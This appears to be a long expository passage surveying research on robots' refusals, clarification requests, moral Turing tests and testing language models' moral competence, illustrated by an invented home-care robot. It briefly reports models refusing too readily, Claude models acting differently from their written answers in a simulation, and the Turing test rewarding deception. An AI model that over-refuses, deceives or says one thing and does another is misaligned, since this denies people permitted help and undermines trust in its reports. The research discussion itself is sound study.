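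Starr and colleagues asked whether a robot adviser should recommend what people expect of a robot or what they expect of the person it is advising. In their version of the dilemma, a repairman in a coal mine asks his assistant, who is either a human or a robot, whether to divert the train. Participants trusted advice to divert the train more than advice to leave it alone, whether a human or a robot gave it (4.66 against 3.92 on a scale from 0 to 7). So on this question a robot could give the same advice as a human. But people would blame the robot more, especially for advising the repairman to leave the train alone, for which participants rated the robot's blame at 5.26 out of 10 and the human's at 3.39. These averages leave out the 39% of people in the robot group who objected that a robot can't be blamed.

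### What a question implies

Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot knows two people of that name. If it replies "Sean McColl or Sean Bailey?", it seems willing to punch one of them, though it has asked only for a surname. The philosopher Paul Grice called this sort of unstated meaning an implicature. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for information it needs. A robot that was going to refuse in either case would not need the surname, so the listener concludes that it might comply.

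A robot told to punch Sean may ask which Sean, even if its norms forbid punching anybody. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams traced this kind of reply to the order in which robots process language. When a phrase could refer to two things, DIARC, the architecture that turns sentences into logic, asked which one the person meant before it checked whether the action was permissible. If the robot then refused to punch Sean Bailey, its refusal would not show that it would also refuse to punch Sean McColl.

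In a test of the effect, 58 people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. In the first video, a man asks whether Dan's experiment is still running, and Pepper points to a computer that has been running it all night. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Their answers to the first question averaged around 2 on a scale from 1 (impermissible) to 7. Half of them then saw a video in which the man tells Pepper to knock over "the computer" and Pepper asks whether he means the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer.

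Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the exchange about knocking it over, which is a large effect. People in this group became more inclined to think the robot saw nothing wrong with the act, and more tolerant of it themselves.

However, the two groups saw different commands as well as different questions. Participants may have assumed that a colleague who calmly asks for a computer to be knocked over has a good reason, and that alone could have raised the ratings. Jackson and Williams admit this, and add that hearing the idea again might have had the same effect.

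### Checking before asking

The solution is to do the moral reasoning before the robot replies. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, had DIARC list every reading of an ambiguous command and simulate each one in a temporary copy of its model of the world. The robot sets aside any reading that involves a forbidden action or state, or something it can't do, and records the reason. Its reply depends on how many readings are left.

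| Readings left | What the robot says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Explains why it cannot carry out each one | Waits |
| One | Says that it assumes the person meant this one | Starts on it |
| Two or more | Asks which of these the person meant | Waits |

In one example, a robot may fetch a plastic vase but not a fragile one. When told to get "the vase", it says that it can't get the fragile one and assumes the person wants the plastic one, which it then goes to fetch. The assumption could be wrong, for instance if there is a third vase the robot can't see, but the robot has already checked that the action is allowed. If a wrong guess would have serious consequences, the designer can make the robot ask for confirmation. The method becomes impractical for a command such as "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of interpretations.

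The evaluation used 80 participants and a new pair of videos. In both, a man alone in the office decides he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal found the theft less permissible and were much surer that the robot would think so too. They also rated the refusal as more appropriate and the robot as more intelligent.

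This experiment is better evidence that the robot's words affect people's judgement, because the man made the same request in both videos. But nobody rated the theft beforehand, so the question may have weakened the norm, the refusal may have strengthened it, or both. The ratings are also all answers to a questionnaire, and it is unknown whether anyone would behave differently or still hold the altered view an hour later.

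The repair also has a gap that would matter in the home-care robot's work. The robot checks whether it may read a letter aloud, but it doesn't check the sentence it uses to refuse. Suppose the resident has received two letters, one from her church and one from a cancer clinic, and a visitor says "Read me her letter." The older system would ask whether he meant the one from the church or the one from the clinic. The repaired system would say that it assumes he wants the church's letter, since it isn't allowed to read him the one from the cancer clinic. Both replies would tell the visitor that the clinic had written to her.

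A system that imitates human conversation might avoid the original problem without any repair. Most people told to knock over a computer would ask why rather than which one, as one participant did in a later study of a similar request. The robot that asked the misleading question had explicit norms, but its designers had not connected them to every part of its speech.

### Robots as a source of norms

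Jackson and Williams worry more broadly, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, that talking robots will influence what people regard as acceptable. They compare these robots with self-driving cars. If every self-driving car kept the same distance from the car in front, other drivers might start doing so too, but only as a side effect. A talking robot, however, can object to what someone does, excuse it or tell them off, and people tend to treat it as a member of the group when it does.

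The researchers concede that their experiments on clarification had no human speaker for comparison. A person who asked which computer to knock over might have shifted the ratings at least as much. The case for special care with robots may therefore depend less on how persuasive each one is than on how many share the same software. A fault in a dialogue system could affect every home that has the robot, whereas a carer's careless wording affects one household at a time.

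### How to word a refusal

Refusing a request can embarrass the person who made it. Linguists describe this as a threat to "face", which covers the wish to be liked and respected and to be free of impositions. People soften the threat, but less so when the request was worse. An early experiment that Jackson and Williams describe suggested that robots should do the same. Participants liked a robot less when it answered a fairly mild request with the less polite of two refusals, and they thought the more polite refusal wasn't harsh enough for the worse request.

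Later work found a limit to this. In 2024, Terran Mott and colleagues tested four styles of refusal on 31 students at an engineering university and found that they preferred a robot to be direct. *We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, repeated the experiment in 2026 with 200 people online. In the videos they watched, Sam and Riley are building circuits with the help of a robot that also hands out the codes they need to get paid. When Sam leaves the room, Riley asks the robot to tamper with the codes, help with cheating, join in bullying Sam or play a prank. Each participant saw all four requests and all four styles of reply, in different combinations.

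The replies to the visitor in the table below are invented to illustrate the styles. The scores are averages on scales from 1 to 7, where a higher harshness score means a less polite reply.

| Style | How the home-care robot might answer the visitor | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No. It is wrong to ask me that." | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal | "I'm sorry, but the rules do not allow me to share that." | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
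| Friendly | "Come on, we don't gossip in this house!" | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | "People do value their privacy." | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants found the formal refusal both the most polite and the most appropriate, so a designer doesn't have to choose between directness and politeness. The hint seemed harsher than the formal refusal and was the least likely to work, although it should be the gentlest of the four according to the linguists' theory. One participant complained that some replies gave neither a yes nor a no.

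Mott and colleagues infer that human ways of being polite don't transfer directly to robots. That may be right, but none of their videos showed a person refusing, and participants might have disliked hints from a human teammate too. Their advice to use blunt refusals for serious wrongs and formal ones for social slights also goes beyond their data, which gave no clear evidence that the best style depended on the request. All four styles scored above the midpoint for appropriateness, so the differences are modest. Riley was also always trying to do something wrong, whereas a frightened son who asks what his mother is taking is not, and these results don't show that he would want to hear about the rules.

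The participants' written comments may be better evidence that a robot's refusal differs from a person's. About 20 of the 200 raised, unprompted, what data the robot collected or who would see it. Some asked whether it would tell Sam or a supervisor, and others whether it had any authority over the two people. When a colleague says "I can't do that for you", few people wonder whether there is a recording. A robot that refuses politely may still leave someone worried about that, and better wording won't help unless the robot can truthfully say who will hear of the request.

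### Which reason to give

A robot often has more than one reason to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied commands that were both wrong and difficult. In their videos, a man tells a small Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. After each command, the 97 participants watched four refusals and picked the one they preferred, making 291 choices in total.

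| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

Nearly nine in ten of the participants' choices included the moral reason, regardless of how difficult the action was or what was in the cup. A robot that mentions only its weak arms implies that it would throw the coffee if they were stronger, just as a robot that asks which computer to knock over implies that it is willing to knock one over. Participants disagreed about whether the robot should also mention the difficulty. Some thought this weakened the moral point, and others thought it would discourage the man from asking again. The researchers had already told participants what the robot could and couldn't do, so they may have undervalued hearing it from the robot.

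This result counts against having a robot report whichever check fails first. Briggs and Scheutz's robot looks for a stored plan before it considers permissibility, so if someone told it to poison the soup, it would reply that it did not know how. The home-care robot has a similar problem because its speech system has no access to the medicine records. It could truthfully say "I don't have that information", but the visitor might reasonably infer that it would tell him if it could.

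Most robots that refuse on moral grounds say that the action would violate a norm. Tom Williams, Ruchen Wen and others have proposed an alternative based on Confucian role ethics, in which being good largely consists of living up to one's roles and relationships. A robot that follows this approach would say that it would not be a good teammate if it obeyed. The home-care robot could tell the visitor that a good carer doesn't discuss a resident's medicine, which reminds him of both the norm and the robot's relationship with the resident. Which kind of reason people prefer seems to depend on the context. A robot may also claim a role that others don't accept. "A good friend wouldn't tell you" presumes a friendship that the resident may not recognise, and the participants in Mott's experiments did not like familiarity from a robot.

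### GPT-4's refusals

Designers could let a language model choose the reason a robot gives for refusing. In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) gave GPT-4 eight written scenarios in which someone asks a robot to do something it shouldn't, such as giving a student an exam answer or ordering carrot cake for a friend who hates it. The model ranked five replies: agreeing, refusing without a reason, and three refusals that cited the context, the robot's role, or both. The researchers then gave 100 people one scenario each.

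GPT-4 never ranked agreement among its top three replies, and in seven scenarios it ranked agreement last. The exception was a pharmacist's request for help in dispensing medicine that the patient had already received. There, GPT-4 ranked agreement fourth, and last place went to a refusal on the absurd grounds that "a good teammate will not help another teammate dispense medication".

 

GPT-4's reasons were less like people's. Its first choice mentioned the robot's role in seven of the eight scenarios, and it preferred the context alone only in the pharmacy. When people wrote their own refusals and gave a reason, they most often referred to the context, such as an exam being in progress. When asked which kind of reason mattered most, 64 of the 100 people chose differently from GPT-4.

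Yet 80 of the 100 participants rated GPT-4's preferred reply as appropriate or highly appropriate. Their ratings depended on whether they agreed that the robot should refuse, and hardly at all on whether they agreed with its reason. Perhaps people accept any relevant reason. Wen and colleagues also suggest a more worrying explanation, that people assume the robot knows something they don't and so find its reason persuasive. They concluded that a language model could serve as a first line of defence against bad commands, but nobody should rely on it to explain why a command is bad.

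The study used only text, and GPT-4 had to choose from stilted replies that the researchers had written, whereas current models compose their own. Current models are good at recognising harmful instructions in writing, as Gemini 4 Argon's results show, but Pattison's group found that many refuse too readily. These results mostly concern what a model agrees to do and don't establish whether its reasons have come closer to the ones people would give.

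### Imitating approved robot speech

Supporters of imitation can reply that a robot doesn't have to copy human speech. Behaviour cloning works with any examples, so an agency could collect things that people approve of a robot saying and train on those. This answers the objection that human conduct is the wrong target, but such examples are harder to get than examples of human speech.

Carers' everyday speech offers many examples to imitate, but few robots have yet had to refuse a request, so someone would have to write the robot's replies, have a language model draft them, or speak through the robot from another room. The people who approve these replies would need to know that the speaker is a robot, what it looks like and what its job is, since all of these may affect what they expect. They would also have to judge some replies that no carer would give, such as "Only a human may decide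 that."

The agency would then have to deal with disagreement. If it trained a robot on the 291 choices in Hanson's experiment and the robot reproduced them in proportion, the robot would leave out the moral reason in 33 of every 291 refusals, or about one in nine, although hardly anyone wanted that. The agency could train only on the more popular replies, but it would still have to choose between the top two, which were almost tied. A designer working with explicit norms could use the experiment to write a single rule, that every refusal on moral grounds must give the moral reason, and leave the wording to a language model.

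Ratings of appropriateness would be a poor way to select the examples, because many people approved of GPT-4's replies but preferred a different reason. Asking people to choose between replies, as Hanson and colleagues did, or to write their own would reveal more. But approval can't settle every question. In Wen's study, 19 of the 100 participants thought the robot should carry out the request, and some of them believed a robot should obey whatever it is told. Leaving their answers out of the training data would apply a norm about obedience, just as deleting the carers' gossip applied one about confidentiality.

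Robot speech can also change the standards of the people judging it. Someone who has just heard a robot ask which computer to knock over may be more tolerant of knocking computers over, and so more likely to approve of the question. The agency would need to measure people's views of the act before and after they hear each reply, as Jackson and Williams did in 2019, and reject replies that shift those views in the wrong direction. It would also have to repeat these tests from time to time. Participants in the 2019 experiment rated their experience with robots and AI at about 2 out of 7, and a family that has lived with a robot for five years may want it to talk quite differently.

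## The moral Turing test and what it rewards

Choosing a robot's replies by what people approve of resembles a game Alan Turing proposed in 1950. He offered it as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and has a limited time to work out which is which. If judges are wrong often enough, the computer can imitate a human being, and Turing found that more interesting than whether it thinks.

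Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). Their moral Turing test limits the conversation to morality. If judges can't identify the machine more often than they would by guessing, then "the machine is, on this criterion, a moral agent", as quoted by Stahl in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*.

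The moral Turing test is attractive because nobody has to choose an ethical theory before using it. A utilitarian may think the home-care robot should weigh the consequences of telling a visitor about the tablets, while a Kantian may think it should keep the confidence regardless. Philosophers have not settled that disagreement and an engineer can't wait until they do, but the utilitarian and the Kantian can both serve as judges in the test.

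Allen's group had doubts about its own idea because a test of conversation rewards a machine for talking well about morality. That might satisfy a Kantian, who thinks a moral agent has to reason in a certain way, but other people care more about what the agent does. So the group suggested giving judges pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine had done, with identifying details removed. Judges might still recognize the machine because it consistently behaved better than people, and it would be odd to fail it for that. In the comparative moral Turing test, judges therefore say which of the two agents is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't pick it significantly more often than the human.

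They worried about this version too. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of actions and pick the robot as the less moral agent in 45. The robot passes, even if one of those 45 actions was refusing to tell a paramedic which drugs an unconscious woman was taking. People also often behave badly, so doing no worse than a person may not be good enough.

### Arnold and Scheutz's objections

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that imitation is the wrong basis for judging an autonomous system, even when judges compare actions instead of talk. They prefer verification, in which the system's design shows how it decides.

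To win Turing's game, a machine has to pass itself off as a person, so the test rewards deception. If a judge asks the home-care robot whether it ever lied to its mother, a truthful answer will identify it at once, so it has to invent a mother to do well. This is a serious fault in a live conversation, but researchers can avoid it by showing judges written answers to questions that aren't about the speaker. The comparative test also avoids it, because a machine can pass that test even when everybody knows it is a machine.

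Arnold and Scheutz also point out that a machine can give good reasons and then not act on them. Bhamidipaty's simulated robot supports this point, since the Claude models' conduct in it differed from their written answers.

Judging actions deals with that problem, but an action doesn't show why the agent did it. A robot whose speech system has no access to the medicine records looks as discreet as a good carer until the paramedic arrives and needs to know about the medicines. A defender of the test can add the paramedic to the list of cases, but Scheutz's point that designers can't list all moral situations in advance applies to testers too.

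The comparative version was meant to avoid penalising machines for behaving better than people. Arnold and Scheutz think a human standard still lets a system pass while doing less than it is capable of. Suppose the resident told her carer in March that the neighbour mustn't hear about a new prescription, and in June the carer mentions it to the neighbour. A human carer who had forgotten the request would have some excuse, unlike a robot that keeps a record of every conversation, yet judges who saw both make this mistake would score them equally.

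Judges in a blind test also don't know which agent is the robot. This keeps prejudice out of the scores, but the judges may need that information to assess an act properly. People's reactions to forced medication suggested that the right act for a nurse may be the wrong one for a robot.

Arnold and Scheutz criticize the use of imitation in evaluation. The fact that people learn their own roles by imitation is a good objection to keeping it out of training, but a way of learning a job needn't be a way of checking that someone can do it. A student nurse copies a senior nurse's bedside manner long before she understands it, and nobody holds that against her. Her examiners still ask why she gave a particular dose and what she would do if the patient's breathing slowed, rather than whether a patient could tell her from the senior nurse.

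In *The Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Bohn argues that passing the test is sufficient for acting morally, though a machine that fails might also act morally. On this reading, it hardly matters that an honest or unusually good machine would fail. Bohn's defence is weaker in the case of the robot with no access to the records, which could pass on the neighbour's question without taking anything moral into account. Whether that counts as acting morally depends on whether performance is enough or the machine also needs competence, and a defender of a behavioural test has to say that performance is enough.

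### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

For more than twenty years people discussed the test without running it systematically. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, then tried both versions on GPT-4. Five of their ten short scenarios described moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, and five described breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and the researchers picked the best answer for each scenario. They gave GPT-4 the same question with a length limit and kept its first answer.

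The 286 American adults in the final sample saw the answers side by side and compared them on ten qualities. Nobody had told them that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's answers higher overall, agreed with them more, and thought their author more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, though no more compassionate. Over ten pairs, the average participant picked GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in about three more pairs than the student, but as the more virtuous author in only about one more. GPT-4 still passed the comparative test, against students chosen for writing well.

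Stahl doubted in 2004 that computers could pass a moral Turing test, because they process data without understanding what it means, and he thought understanding required a body and a life in the world. GPT-4 passed the comparative version with neither, though this doesn't prove that it understood anything.

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right 71% of the time on average across the ten pairs, so GPT-4 failed the original test.

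How badly GPT-4 failed depends partly on the statistical threshold and the number of judges. In the scenario about setting a fire, 166 of the 286 participants identified GPT-4, too few to beat chance by the researchers' strict threshold, so it passed. In the scenario about shooting a dog, 168 did, and it failed. A machine identified 53% of the time would fail with a few thousand judges and almost certainly pass with twenty. Allen's definition doesn't specify how far above 50% the identification rate must be for a machine to fail, so anyone using the original test has to decide.

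### Recognised for being better?

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were better. Suppose a judge prefers the machine's answer in seven pairs out of ten. When she learns that a machine wrote one answer in each pair, she decides that machines write better than students and identifies the answer she preferred as the machine's every time. She is right seven times out of ten, so the machine fails the original test because of the same preferences that let it pass the comparative one.

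Another judge with the same preferences expects machines to be morally clumsy, so she always identifies the worse answer as the machine's and is right three times out of ten. If enough judges are like her, the machine passes the original test as well. The result can therefore depend on what people believe about machines at the time, even if the answers stay the same.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 had a recognisable style. Its answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. When the researchers asked participants what differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length, although they said so only after learning that a machine was involved. The results for the two kinds of scenario also fit badly with the idea that participants identified GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. They preferred its answers by a wider margin when the act was a moral wrong than when it breached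 a convention, yet they identified it slightly less often, about 70% of the time compared with 73%. If they had been judging by quality, one would expect the reverse, though the two sets of scenarios may differ in other ways.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, give more support to the explanation from style. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two models in the GPT-3.5 family, which were already outdated when the study came out. New participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct guess, identified the source 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one. They tended to attribute an answer to a person if it was short, had typing errors or used "I". The researchers then had another model shorten the older model's answers and add some mistakes. Detection fell below 60% but stayed above chance. People still treated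 typing errors as a sign of a human author, even though both sources now made about equally many.

Participants in this study also agreed more with answers they believed a person had written, regardless of who wrote them. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models' answers than with people's. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people like the machine's answers but deny that a machine wrote them. This is the opposite of a judge recognizing the better answer and attributing it to the machine. But the two effects appear together only when the two models' results are combined. In those dilemmas, people clearly preferred the newer model's answers but showed no clear bias against answers they thought came from a machine. With the older model, they showed a clear bias but no clear preference for the model's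 answers.

Shortening the older model's answers and adding typing errors also brought agreement in the hard dilemmas back to about even. The shortening may have removed some of the reasoning, but people may also have been agreeing partly because of how the answers were written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni's paper in the same journal, likewise attributes the higher ratings to style.

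### GPT-4 against a professional

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. He is a more demanding opponent than an undergraduate. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on Appiah's replies. They also gave it one example of his writing so that the two would sound alike.

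The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy with experience of ethical questions. None of them knew who had written each piece of advice. Judges who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful, while those who had to choose between the two picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but their panel was too small for that margin to mean much. Still, the result doesn't depend on laypeople missing flaws that any specialist would see.

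Meincke and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and others. People in that study rated GPT-4o's ethical advice more trustworthy and more correct than advice from a representative sample of humans, and again preferred it to Appiah's. Meincke and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of Appiah's columns. Evidence on whether people can detect AI advice is mixed. In other work they cite, people could not tell ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of professional advisers.

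Their main experiment, with 642 participants, tested how knowing the source of advice affects people's preferences. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred to get it from a human expert. Among people who read both the human's and the AI's advice, 53.2% favoured the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% did when they weren't. The large drop after reading is hard to interpret, because the researchers first asked whom people would rather hear from and then which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels, about seven percentage points, is easier to interpret because the question was the same with and without them.

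People always know that a robot in their house is a robot, so a blind test overstates how well they would receive its advice, at least until they get used to it.

### Putting the test in a robot

Every experiment above used written passages, and GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 models are several generations old. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a total Turing test, in which a machine has to match what people do in the physical world as well as what they say. This is closer to what a conversational robot needs, but it seems hopeless as a practical test because judges would see that the robot isn't human.

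*Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* describes a test in which the robot's appearance doesn't give away the answer. The researchers asked participants to tell when a person was controlling AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which looks the same either way.

Someone could do the same with the home-care robot. A carer in another room would control its speech and movement for half of the visits, and software would control them for the other half. Judges watching the recordings would see things that no written answer contains, such as whether the robot lowers its voice near a sleeping woman or leaves the pill box in view while declining to discuss it. This would partly answer the objection that a machine may talk well and act badly. It wouldn't reveal the robot's reasons, and a carer working through a camera may behave worse than she would at the bedside, which would make the test easier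 for the software to pass.

### The same refusal from different machines

A resident already knows that her robot is a machine, but she needs to know what kind, because that affects how it is likely to go wrong. The same polite refusal could come from a hidden operator, a fixed set of replies, written rules or a language model.

In *Hidden Scarecrows*, Mott and Williams (2024) looked at what people assume. They had shown 200 participants videos of a robot refusing unethical requests, using the circuit-building scenario from Mott's politeness experiments. At the end, they asked what else participants would want to know if they were evaluating the robot in real life.

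Many wrote as though the robot had learned from data. They wanted to know what the data contained, whether it covered people making inappropriate requests, or whether the robot had any training in empathy or sarcasm. Many others pictured the robot following a set of instructions. One asked which keywords the robot used to identify what it was answering, and another wondered why it needed banter and insults in its database. A few realised it could be either and said they would want to find out which.

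Mott and Williams didn't ask anyone to guess how the robot worked, and they don't report how many people made each assumption, so the study can't give an error rate. But these people watched the same robot and formed incompatible ideas of how it worked, so its behaviour evidently wasn't enough to tell them.

Misunderstanding how a robot produces its responses can do harm. People who don't realise that a language model is producing the robot's words may not watch for false statements, as Mott and Williams point out, and those who don't realise that the robot follows rules may get frustrated when it ignores an attempt to change the subject. The resident's daughter might believe that a fixed rule protects her mother's records, and she could watch the robot politely refuse requests for months without learning that a visitor with a sad enough story could persuade it to share them.

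### What judges notice and what they miss

The test is still useful because it is cheap and requires no ethical theory. Aharoni's group paid $3 to each person who finished the survey, or about $900 in total. An engineer could afford to repeat the test with every new version of a robot's software.

The moral Turing test avoids a choice between Kant and utilitarianism, but the judges bring their own opinions, so the result isn't neutral between religious and secular families, or between people who think a robot should obey its owner and people who don't. The human answers used for comparison can also reflect someone's opinions. In Aharoni's study, the raters who selected the undergraduates' answers scored each one partly on how much they agreed with it.

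Human judges are also good at noticing awkwardness that no written rule covers. If they compare a carer with the elder-care system that questions a widow about her dead husband, they will immediately pick out the machine. This is probably the best argument for running the test on a system that reasons from written norms and speaks in templates.

Developers go wrong when they treat the score as a measure of moral judgement. Commercial language models have already practised something very like this test, because they are trained on people's ratings. A persuasive answer does well whether or not it is right. Aharoni and colleagues worry that this could lead people to accept harmful moral guidance uncritically.

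An agency could still use judges to compare ways of wording a refusal, as long as it checked separately whether the robot should refuse and what each wording reveals. Otherwise the judges might well give the highest mark for tact to a refusal that reveals what the tablets are for.

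## Testing whether a model reasons or only reproduces reasoning

When judges prefer a model's advice to a columnist's, they are rating its moral performance, meaning whether it produces morally appropriate outputs, whatever the cause. Their preference doesn't establish moral competence, which requires the model to produce those outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* that existing tests can't establish moral competence in a language model. Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, told UAB Reporter (2026) that people who speak of "moral expertise" in these models presume a capacity that nobody has tests for.

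Haas and colleagues call the main difficulty the facsimile problem. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that a language model's answers may mirror patterns in its training data without any ethical reasoning behind them. In the well-known Heinz dilemma, for example, a man can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether he may steal it. A model can reproduce their verdicts, and asking it to explain its answer doesn't help much, because it can reproduce their published reasons too.

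*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting people's moral verdicts, as Delphi did, to predicting their answers to maths questions, including the wrong ones. A system could predict those answers perfectly and still be bad at maths.

### Changing one detail at a time

Haas's team proposes tests that should be hard for a model that only imitates reasoning. Some are adversarial, designed to make the model fail. They use questions no model has seen, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father is also a half-brother, so there is little commentary to copy. They also put the same question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers depending on whether they had to pick an option or write a short reply.

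Confirmatory tests are meant to provide positive evidence that a model's answer depends on the morally relevant details of a scenario. The tester adds or removes relevant and irrelevant details and checks which ones change the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week should not change the answer.

The table applies this to the home-care robot. One hypothesis is that the robot's answer depends on whether the resident has consented and whether anyone is in danger. The other is that it depends on how closely the conversation resembles ones in the training text.

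| The scenario | If consent and danger decide the answer | If resemblance decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour asks on Monday what she takes | Refuses | Refuses |
| He asks on Tuesday instead | Refuses | Probably refuses |
| He is dressed as a paramedic for a costume party | Refuses | May tell him |
| She said this morning that he could know | Tells him | May refuse, as carers usually do |

A tester learns little from the first two rows, since both hypotheses predict a refusal. Suppose a robot that reasons has a 90% chance of getting the last two rows right, and one that only imitates reasoning has a 30% chance. Passing then triples the odds that the robot reasons. Repeating the test with a cousin or a cleaner needn't triple them again, because an imitator that has picked up the pattern for consent will probably pass all of those versions. The tester needs scenarios in which the right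 answer depends on different considerations.

An imitator could in principle pass every test of this kind. If training on text has made a model's answers depend on consent and danger, even in situations nobody has written about, the model meets May's definition of competence, and it would be odd to deny that because of how it learned. So the tests can separate shallow imitation from sensitivity to reasons, but not systems that imitate from systems that reason. May thinks no current system is morally competent but a future one might be.

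### Picking out what matters

The Heinz dilemma was one of 12 published cases in Kilov's first experiment. Six models and some members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named further information that would be useful. The researchers selected the best human response to each case, and 590 people compared pairs of responses. None of the models did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks.

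The relevant features of a published case are easier to identify because its writer has already cut irrelevant details and chosen morally loaded words like "steal". For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded language and left in irrelevant information. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. According to the fitted scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would beat the human one 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, so either their training made little difference to these tasks or the judges couldn't recognise the difference it made.

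The irrelevant details may have made the models perform worse, or the models may have done well in the first experiment because the published cases were in their training data, as the facsimile problem would suggest. The second experiment changed both factors at once, and 12 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Lazar, who worked on that study, describes a later one that compares each case with a noisier version of itself. His group generated over 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. They then added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or distractions borrowed from another paper. The noise completely disrupted a very small model's answers, but the other models named largely the same features with and without it. Lazar thinks spotting what matters in a short text may be more or less solved, but he concedes that the test may be too easy. The test also compares a model's list with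 its own earlier list, so a model that missed the same feature both times would look robust.

### Marking the reasons

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations pay too much attention to verdicts and too little to reasoning. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to score the reasoning. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. A model earns the points for a negatively weighted criterion by avoiding what the criterion describes.

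Suppose the criteria for the visitor's question were noting that the resident hasn't consented (+3), offering to ask her (+2) and revealing what the tablets are for (−3). A reply that notes the lack of consent and doesn't reveal what the tablets are for, but doesn't offer to ask her, scores 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. If it also reveals that the tablets are for her heart, it scores only 3, or 38%.

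Chiu's team used a language model to mark the reasoning that other models wrote before answering, or a summary of it where the company hides the original. GPT-5's reasoning met 84.6% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 51.5% of those for weighing considerations against one another. Scores on maths and coding tests did not predict which models would do well.

These marks are reasonable by human standards. To check the marking, philosophers wrote careful analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, each about 500 words long. Their best work averaged 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1, whichever side they argued for. An analysis of that length has no room for every consideration, and a good one includes only some of them.

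Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that the philosophers' task was to list everything a good analysis should contain, while the models' task was only to write an analysis. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write such lists for 100 of the cases, the lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria. The same models' open answers had scored between 68% and 72%.

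Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the criteria. Some combined two requirements or required a point to be expressed in a particular way, although the philosophers had been told to keep each criterion general. GPT-5.4 rewrote the 44% that broke this instruction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

The lists are good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a case. But Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered 81.2% of the human criteria with its list, even though its open answers scored 54.4%. Reciting considerations is what an imitator trained on a lot of text would do best, so the lists do little to resolve the facsimile problem. The rewritten criteria have a similar weakness. General criteria are easier for any answer to satisfy, and the two smallest models gained about as much as the others. Zhu and Lazar accept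 that their results don't settle whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Coherence across cases

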